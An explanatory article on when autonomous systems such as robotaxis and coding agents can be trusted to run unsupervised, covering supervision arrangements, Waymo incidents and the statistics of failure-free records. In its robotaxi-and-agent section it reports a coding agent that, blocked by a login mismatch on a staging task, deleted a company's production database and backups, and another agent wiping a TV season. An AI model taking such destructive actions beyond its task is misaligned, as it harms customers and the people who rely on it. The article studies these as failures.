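# When autonomous systems can be trusted to work without human supervision

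## What supervision does, and what a track record is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, underwater vehicles, some industrial robots, and software agents that write and run code on a company's computers. Many of these systems start work under supervision, meaning that a person either approves their actions beforehand or watches and can step in before harm occurs. Supervision costs money and takes time. A taxi company that keeps a driver behind the wheel still has to pay that driver, so operators want to take the driver out. Whether they should depends on how the system behaves without supervision, which nobody has seen much of when operators have to decide.

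Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to a person. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. For cars, the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets its levels by the roles of the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. For software agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a mediocre agent left alone with a simple job has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. On this view, improving a system does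 not by itself end supervision, because somebody has to decide to remove it.

### Who can step in, and how fast

For the question of trust, the important thing about any form of supervision is when the person acts relative to the harm.

Under prior approval, each action waits until a person agrees to it. The approver has time to consider the request and can stop any harm they recognise from it. The delay rules out prior approval for ordinary driving, where the steering needs constant correction, and in software the repeated requests wear people down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suggests that such review can become a habit. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, because it was defending a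 change to more automatic operation in its own product. Still, someone who has approved a hundred requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. Designers can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions on a list of risky ones, but any risky action missing from the list will then go ahead without approval.

A safety driver, who sits in the car and can take the wheel, supervises by live watching. The driver has to notice a problem, understand it and act before it does harm. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, and measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard to the driver's own braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car going 65 miles an hour covers about 260 feet. Holding a phone or another device added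 1.33 seconds, and means in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers on real roads can be quicker. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded.

Neither average is a good guide to crash risk. Most drivers respond in close to the average time, but a few take far longer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these few determine the risk of collision. The extreme case is a driver who has fallen asleep. They also warn that a fast response can be a bad one, since drivers in several experiments braked or steered quickly but dangerously when time was short. They decline to derive a safe time allowance from their data. One can say that a watcher who is still paying attention prevents harms that build up over several seconds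 and give some warning.

As people gain experience with software agents, they seem to move from approving the agent's actions to watching them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by Anthropic in which experienced users stopped approving each step and let the agent run, for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions. They also interrupted more often when something looked odd. Interrupting helps only if the problem develops slowly enough for someone to stop it, or if someone can undo it.

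In a third arrangement, the person is elsewhere and on call. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs its cars this way. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) describes the helpers' job as answering requests from the driving software. They do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way to helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and the helper must then read the question and look at the scene. So remote help suits problems that can wait while the car is stopped, such as a blocked lane or an object that the software cannot classify.

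Remote supervision does little to prevent collisions. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote helper acted only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb.

Remote helpers can also introduce a mistake into a situation that the machine had handled properly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software prompted a remote helper to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, the helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.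 Nobody was hurt. Seven driverless vehicle companies had assured US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. All seven refused to tell the senator how often their helpers intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the driving record is due to the machine alone.

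In the last arrangement, nobody intervenes while the system runs. A person may read the logs or switch the system off afterwards, but protection has to come from what engineers did beforehand, such as testing the system, limiting its speed in software, withholding permissions, or keeping a backup it cannot reach.

A vehicle can be supervised for some failures and unsupervised for others. A Waymo car can ask a person for help when a road is blocked, but nobody can step in in time when a child steps off the curb. It therefore makes sense to assess supervision separately for each kind of failure, and to call a system unsupervised for a given failure when no person could intervene before the failure causes harm.

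### Why a street differs from a factory cell

Machines have worked unsupervised in factories for decades. A factory robot arm handles parts of known shape in a fenced cell, and a switch on the gate cuts its power when somebody walks in. The engineers can list what may happen in the cell because they designed it to allow very few possibilities. They can also fit a complicated machine with a simple, conventional safety device. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues accept that such devices can contain the risks of AI in a controlled place like a factory, but doubt that they carry over easily to open ones.

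An open setting has no clear boundaries. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes such environments as evolving, sometimes changing abruptly, and possibly including adversaries. Nobody can list in advance every situation that will arise on a city street. People on the street also respond to the machine. A driver stuck behind a cautious robotaxi may swing out to overtake, and pedestrians who learn that such cars always yield may start walking in front of them. In software, an attacker may study an agent to misuse it. These reactions to the system change the conditions under which it works, so a test that leaves them out differs somewhat from real use.

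Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that "unknown unknowns" are unavoidable for systems in the real world, and that being unaware of them can lead to unjustified confidence. A completed checklist shows only that the system can handle the situations its makers thought of. Somebody has to watch the system operate and keep a count of the results to learn how it handles other situations.

### What to count

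Counting a system's results requires defining its operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the system has approval. For a car, the domain might be certain districts of one city, in any weather but snow. The car industry's term is operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature "is specifically designed to function". Results from inside the domain give no direct information about how the system performs outside it.

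Exposure is the amount of operation over which one counts failures, in miles, tasks, decisions or whatever unit fits the work. A failure is an event of a kind specified beforehand. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that one crash upsets the statistics of a short test, and that the manufacturer may then argue that the crash should not count because it was a freak event, another driver's fault, or something the next software version has fixed. Any of these may be true, but if the manufacturer decides after each crash whether to count it, the total will depend on how persuasive its arguments are. Troubitsyna and colleagues also recommend weighing failures by severity, so that a scraped bumper does not count as much as a death.

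The failure rate is the probability of a specified failure per unit of exposure, for example injury crashes per million miles. Nobody observes it directly, so people estimate it from a track record, which is the logged history of the system's real operation, including its failures and the conditions it met. The conditions matter as much as the total. A million miles on dry suburban roads at noon is a different record from a million miles in a wet city centre at closing time, even if the number of crashes is the same. The software version matters too. In December 2025 Waymo notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses. The Austin incident described above happened a month later, so anyone compiling the record must work out which miles and failures belong to which version.

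### A robotaxi and a software agent

Two cases show how differently these terms apply.

One example is a robotaxi in a new city. In July 2026, Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By early September, it was gradually letting the public into the driverless cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On October 14, it opened the service in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Waymo's fleet was already driving more than four million miles a week in February, but when the supervisors left the cars in San Diego, very little of the company's record came from driving there without them.

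Miles are the natural unit of exposure for a robotaxi because they are easy to count and allow comparison with human drivers. The serious failure is a crash that injures or kills someone. Passing a school bus that is loading children is worth counting separately even when nobody is hurt, because it is the kind of act that leads to such injuries.

The other case is a software agent with access to a company's live systems. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a mismatch of login credentials. It responded by deleting the production database, which customers depend on, along with the backups. Computing's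 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The cloud provider helped resolve the incident. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, longer than most drivers need to grab a wheel, but a person watching could have done almost nothing in that time. The agent deleted the data with a single command, so there was no gradual lead-up to notice. Only a person reviewing the command before it ran, or a limit on the agent's permissions, would have stopped it. The case also shows that a software agent's intended operating domain may not confine it. The agent was working on a staging task but damaged production,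 because its actual domain was everything its access allowed it to reach.

Exposure is hard to measure here too, because it can be counted in sessions, tasks or individual commands. An agent may issue hundreds of harmless commands in an afternoon and one ruinous one, so its failure rate is low per command but high per working day. Serious failures are easier to identify, such as permanent loss of data, a long outage, a leak of private records, or money sent where it should not go.

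### Three separate questions

How often a system fails is a fact about the system and the domain it works in, whether or not anyone knows the rate.

When failures are rare, a short track record reveals little about the failure rate. Suppose that one robotaxi injures somebody once in a million miles on average, and a rival once in a hundred million. If each drives 10,000 miles, the worse car has a 99% chance of finishing without an injury and the better car a 99.99% chance, so their records will very probably look the same. The better car may be very safe, but its record does not yet show it, and a regulator or a customer has only the evidence to act on. A short formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a given number of failure-free miles. Showing that a harm is rare takes a great many of them.

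Counting outcomes cannot show whether a sensible person could have made the system's individual decisions. The Santa Monica collision is recorded as one injury, whether or not a careful driver would have braked earlier or approached more slowly. In Austin, six vehicles passed the school bus, and only one of them was the Waymo car. The car did what the traffic around it did, but all six broke the Texas law that requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. Which human to compare the system with is a legal question as well as a statistical one. But some decisions fail by any human standard. No competent engineer, stuck on a login problem during a routine task, would delete the customers' database to get past it, and a reviewer can recognize that mistake without a log of a thousand more tasks.

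## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

The formula for the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible starts from a single trial, meaning one unit of exposure. Let p be the failure rate per trial. Assume for now that p never changes and that no trial affects another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 - p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 - p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time, and they call this working at 95% confidence. Writing C for the confidence level, the highest rate that the record has not ruled out is the p that satisfies

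(1 - p)^n = 1 - C.

This p is the confidence bound. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 - C) / ln(1 - p). For small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p, and ln(0.05) is about -3, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/p. Showing that a failure happens at most once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. ISO 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, uses the same formula to set test distances, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

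Suppose somebody tries a software agent on ten jobs and sees no mistakes. Solving the equation for n = 10 gives p = 25.9%. An agent that fails a quarter of its jobs would complete ten without a mistake about one time in eighteen, so the trial is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

If the same person can tolerate a failure in 0.5% of jobs, they need 598 failure-free runs by the equation, which is tedious but possible. The tolerance is far smaller for a car that must match human drivers on deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and ruling out a higher rate for the car takes about 275 million miles without a death.

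### What 95% confidence means

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It does not mean that a system which passes the test has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

If developers submit 1,000 agents to the 598-run test, and 900 of them fail on slightly more than 0.5% of runs while the other 100 never fail, about 45 of the bad agents will pass by luck, along with all 100 good ones. Nearly a third of the agents that pass will then be bad. If instead 900 were good and 100 bad, only about 5 of the 905 that passed would be bad. The test and the confidence level are the same in both cases, so to say how likely it is that a particular system is safe, an assessor also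 needs an estimate of how likely that was before the test.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Ten clean runs are too few to rule out that the agent fails a quarter of the time, but it may also be perfect.

### Why the tolerable rate is often so small

If an agent ruins one job in 10,000 and does 50 jobs every working day, or 12,500 a year, its chance of ruining at least one job in the year is 1 - 0.9999^12,500, or 71%. Few companies would accept that risk if a ruined job could mean a deleted customer database.

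Suppose the company wants the chance of such a failure to be at most 1% a year. The rate must then be no more than about one in 1.2 million jobs, and demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 3.7 million jobs without one, or some 300 years at the same pace. However the work divides into tasks, showing that the chance of failure over some period is at most 1% takes about 300 such periods without a failure. A developer with 300 copies of the agent in use could collect the evidence in a year, provided the copies face varied work.

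### The RAND study

The best-known application of this reasoning to cars is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2016. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough to support three kinds of claim about three kinds of harm. To convert miles into years, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

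| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
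| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is the best case, because it allows no failures. A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, by the general version of the formula. The tester also has to choose the longer distance before the test starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that extending a test after a failure makes a wrong pass more likely than the stated 5%. If a tester plans for 275 million miles, sees one death and then continues to 435 million, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers has about a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the two distances.

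Estimating a failure rate takes much longer than bounding it because a precise estimate requires many failures. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures counted. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% at 95% confidence therefore requires data on (1.96/0.2)^2, or about 96, deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

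Showing a modest improvement is harder still. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would cause 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing this difference would take 5 billion miles, but a car that really was 20% safer would then have only an even chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, over which the safer car would be expected to cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

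Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these numbers low. In particular, they treated the human rate as a known constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It has since stopped falling. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with 1.34 in 2022. At 1.34, a car would need only about 224 million miles without a death to match people, because a target based on human driving gets easier to meet as human driving gets worse. Kalra and Paddock also acknowledge that regulators might ask for less, such as a car that is at most slightly worse than people, which could take fewer miles to show.

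The imagined fleet now looks small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026. At four million miles a week, they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take them more than 50 years. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that developers cannot collect this evidence before they release the cars, and a company that reaches hundreds of millions of driverless miles has done so by putting the cars on public roads first.

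### The limits that engineers found in 1993

A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this requirement as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show, by running the software, that it meets the requirement.

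An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should expect even odds that it will run for the same period again before its first failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, a failure within the next 1,000 is as likely as not. For even odds of lasting a billion hours, the observer would need to have watched a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must more or less believe the software will last that long before the test begins.

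Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar result by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

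Both papers consider a way around the problem, in which developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. The returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs and found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

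Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would produce. Testing also cannot show that failures are unrelated at the very low failure rates that matter here. If shared failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

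These arguments are strongest for the most demanding safety requirements. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate on American roads is about 2.7 per ten million hours, some 270 times the airliner figure. A large taxi fleet can therefore drive enough in a year or two to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, but no realistic amount of test flying could show that an aircraft meets the aviation requirement. Regulators still certify aircraft. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that an aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may make 100 million or more flights over its life. They argue that certification makes sense if the test flights need to support confidence only in a small fleet's first months of service, and if checks on the design have already given strong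 grounds to think the software is free of serious faults.

### When one trial resembles the next

The 3/p rule counts every trial as new evidence. But if a car drives the same empty road 1,000 times in good weather, those 1,000 trials show how it performs in little more than one situation.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this by adding one number to the calculation, the probability that one failure directly follows another. If it equals the ordinary failure rate, the trials are independent and the formula above holds. If it is higher, failures come in clusters with long clean stretches between them. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of trials overall, but after one failure the next trial fails 90% of the time. Failures then arrive in bursts of ten on average, and bursts are ten times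 rarer than single failures would be. In their model, ruling out a 0.5% rate takes about 5,950 clean runs, compared with 598 if the trials were independent.

If test results are perfectly correlated, the first result determines all the others. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million, so tests after the first provide no further evidence.

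Real systems give some reason to worry about this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the example of a driverless car that makes one mistake after another when conditions suddenly change. An early failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause later failures. A long run without observed failures may also occur because the test cases were all easy or because the checking procedure missed the failures.

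Salako and Zhao then work out the least confidence that an assessor could justify while holding even a small suspicion that trials are linked. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with what the assessor knew beforehand. As clean trials accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because, if trials are independent, any fixed failure rate, however low, makes a long run of successes less likely than a short one, whereas a poor system with perfectly linked trials is equally likely to produce either. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean trials support 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 4.7 per 100,000, provided the trials are independent. If the assessor sees even a 0.35% chance that the trials are positively linked, that bound rises to one failure in ten.

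The one-in-ten figure is a worst case, not a forecast. Confidence no longer collapses if the assessor has good grounds to think that the software may contain no faults. Weak links between trials also do little harm. A few scattered failures can even help, because they rule out perfectly linked trials, which would all have passed or all have failed. Testing therefore needs variety as well as volume. Repeating a test that the system has already passed does not show whether the system is good or the test is easy, but testing under new conditions and checking that the log catches failures can.

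### When the system changes during the count

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that this assumption may not hold when the software or its surroundings change. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* analyses Waymo crash reports that span three software versions.

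If the failure rate varied during a clean run of independent trials, the formula still bounds the average rate over the whole run, but passengers are exposed to the latest version's rate. Suppose 275 million miles without a death were split equally among three versions. The newest has driven about 92 million of them, which excludes only rates above 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the human rate in 2013. The earlier miles count in its favour only if there is reason to believe that the updates made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that the obvious way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time again.

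Zhao and colleagues partly defend the simple model. Many cars carry a separate, simpler safety system that can, for example, stop the vehicle. If that system stays the same and catches most dangerous errors, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software may make new kinds of error that the safety system was not built to catch.

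### What crashes can show about deaths

The distance needed is about 3/p, so common harms are much quicker to assess than rare ones. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to support a claim of matching their crash rate. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a system safety mailing list, suggests counting crashes for this reason and estimates from the RAND graph that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them.

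Crashes are worth checking first because a system that crashes more often than people do can be rejected within months, without waiting for deaths. But inferring few deaths from few crashes assumes that the machine's crashes are about as deadly as human ones, and they may be of a different kind. Suppose a driverless car has half as many crashes as people, mostly because it avoids low-speed collisions in traffic, but occasionally fails to see a stationary truck at motorway speed, so that its average crash is three times as likely to kill. After several million miles it would look safer than human drivers, yet it would cause 50% more deaths. Injuries are more similar to deaths than crashes are, and 3.9 million miles without one can still be driven quickly, but inferring few deaths from few injuries requires the same kind of assumption.

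The gap is probably wider for software agents, because small errors and ruinous ones can have different causes. A company can learn within weeks how often an agent edits the wrong file. Even if the agent almost never does, it may still delete a database when a login fails, and the company won't have seen this if no login failed during those weeks.

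## Adding evidence from design, simulation and near misses

A company can make a login fail in a copy of its live systems and watch what the agent does, rather than wait for a real failure. Engineers usually know a good deal about a system before it works alone, including what backup can stop it, how it behaved in simulation and how often it came close to an accident. The 3/p rule takes none of this into account, so a car with a thoroughly checked emergency braking system needs the same 275 million fatality-free miles as one without. Earlier knowledge can shorten the record a claim needs, provided that assessors do not overestimate what they know.

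### Reasoning from partial knowledge

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine earlier knowledge with a system's record. The assessor first uses that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior. The assessor then uses the record to shift probability towards the failure rates that make that record more likely.

The method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody knows that much. When a record contains few or no failures, the guesswork in the prior can determine the result. A flat prior, which treats all rates alike, again requires about 275 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers' death rate. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires only about 176 million. Switching priors therefore cuts the requirement by 99 million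 miles without any new evidence about the car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes for this reason that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor supplies three numbers. The engineering goal, ε, is the failure rate that the developers were aiming for. In their main example it is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers in 2013. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. The floor, written p_l, is a rate that no car could beat, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. They set it at one death per million billion miles. In symbols,

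Pr(rate ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(rate ≥ p_l) = 1.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. Updating each one on the record would give a confidence that the rate is no higher than some bound p, and the method reports the lowest of these.

Zhao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. The proof sorts the rates into those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the claim, and those that violate the claim. Within each range, one suitably chosen rate can replace all the others without changing the answer. Probability in the middle range would help the claim, and nothing the assessor has said requires any there, so the worst prior puts none there. That leaves one rate that meets the goal, with probability θ, and one that violates the claim, with probability 1 - θ.

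If the record is clean, the worst good rate is ε itself, because a car that only just meets the goal is less likely to produce a clean record than a better one. The worst bad rate lies just above p, because a car that only just violates the claim is the bad car most likely to get through the test. After n clean miles, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 - ε)^n / [θ(1 - ε)^n + (1 - θ)(1 - p)^n].

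Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 - θ)/θ] / (p - ε).

For the claim that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million fatality-free miles. Lowering θ to 0.8 roughly doubles the requirement, to 144 million. At θ = 0.5 it is 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure, and at θ = 0.1 it is 476 million. At θ = 0.95 no driving is needed, since the assessor already has the required confidence. The 95% here is a probability that the claim is true, which a classical confidence bound does not provide. But in the 69-million-mile case, the assessor had 90 of those 95 percentage points before any driving.

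This approach requires fewer miles than the classical formula only when the claimed rate is well above the engineering goal, ε. To show that the rate is at most 10% above ε, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs about 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion by the classical formula. No amount of clean driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to think the car might beat its goal.

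Less dangerous work requires a manageable amount of testing. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles in restricted places such as farms, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With θ = 0.9, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with 3,000 under the classical formula.

A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. An assessor who finds the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate, and then uses it to calculate confidence in a bound, can end up with more confidence than the evidence supports. The worst-case prior therefore has to be found separately for each question.

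### When the record contains deaths

Zhao and colleagues also calculate the distances for records that include deaths. One example uses 43 deaths, because a car 20% safer than human drivers would cause about that many over 5 billion miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show such an improvement. The other uses one death and a stricter claim.

| Method, at 95% confidence | 43 deaths; at most 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death; at most 0.412 per 100 million miles |
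|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 4.97 billion miles | 243 million miles |
| Flat prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The classical distances are short partly because they come from an easier test. That test is whether a car with that record beats the human rate of 1.09, while the Bayesian methods require evidence that the rate is below the lower figure in the column heading. The 243 million also depends on an approximation that works badly for a single death, since the exact formula gives 435 million miles just to match human drivers. An exact classical test of the stricter claims would need the same distances as the flat prior.

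Even compared with the flat prior, the conservative method needs about 12 times the distance with 43 deaths and more than three times with one. The reason is the floor on the death rate, p_l. The assessor's stated beliefs leave open the possibility that a car meeting its goal would be almost perfect, with a rate right at p_l. Such a car would have about four chances in a million of killing anyone in 3.88 billion miles. A single death therefore counts heavily against the car meeting its goal, and restoring confidence takes a very long distance without another.

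For the human-level claim with θ = 0.9, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. A company that blames the death on bad luck and asks to continue testing would have to drive roughly 1.5 billion more miles to regain 95% confidence. If its engineers had good grounds for a floor a thousand times higher, the total would fall to about 920 million miles. A strong prior therefore greatly reduces the required mileage if there are no deaths, but reduces it much less after one.

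### Whether anyone can justify 0.9

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the track record of similar systems. An assessor would find what share of them, after similar checks, proved as safe as intended over a long period of operation, then lower that figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the comparison. This is reasonable in some older industries, but no such record exists for driverless cars meant to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Confirming that even one earlier car had met this goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death, or some 130 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in early 2026.

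The goal can be less ambitious. In the formula, the human-level claim depends on p - ε, which hardly changes once ε is well below p. With θ = 0.9, changing the goal from a hundred times safer than people to ten times safer raises the requirement only from 69 million miles to 76 million. A goal of twice as safe raises it to 137 million. An assessor should choose the least ambitious goal that keeps the required mileage manageable, because high confidence in it is easier to defend.

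The best engineering argument for a high θ is that many cars carry a separate, simpler safety system, which engineers can check by conventional means. This argument covers only the errors that the safety system can detect and stop in time. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers still need to investigate how to support sufficiently strong prior beliefs for cars.

Some of the same researchers later tried to fill this gap. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the earlier work did not say where the knowledge would come from, and propose building it up from tests of the machine-learning components. Their method measures how often small changes to an input make a classifier give the wrong answer, and weights the results by how often the system will meet inputs of that kind. They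 tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method gives an error rate for one component on single inputs, so an assessor still has to work out how often such an error would lead to an accident.

Otherwise θ comes from expert judgment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes established procedures in which experts consider possible successes and failures and say how much each would surprise them. American nuclear risk assessments have used such formal methods where measurements were lacking. These procedures reduce some biases and let others inspect the judgment, but they do not uncover a correct value of θ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles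 into a prior, and it recommends the flat prior until such a method exists.

On this evidence, nobody can justify a θ of 0.9 for the goal of a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. For a goal of two or ten times safer, with a simple and well-checked safety system, 0.9 is arguable, but the argument would have to hold up under review by outside experts who are free to use 0.5 instead. Any evidence used to support θ must also stay out of the later record, or it will be counted twice.

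### Simulation and scenario tests

Simulation can supply far more miles than road testing. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with 20 million driven on the road. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, that would have been 36 times the distance needed to show that its cars match human drivers on deaths.

A simulated crash rate applies to the real car only if the simulator reproduces everything that leads to crashes, including what the sensors pick up, how the car handles and how other people behave. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet good enough for simulation to replace road testing entirely, and small inaccuracies can change the results considerably.

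Developers can avoid some of the modelling by feeding recordings from real drives into new software. This works as long as only the software has changed, because a camera with a different resolution or position would have recorded something else. The review found one company's 2021 announcement of a system for converting old recordings to suit new sensors, but no public account of how it works. On a test track the car and its sensors are real, but the surroundings are much simpler than a street, and it is hard to make several vehicles move in exactly the same way each time.

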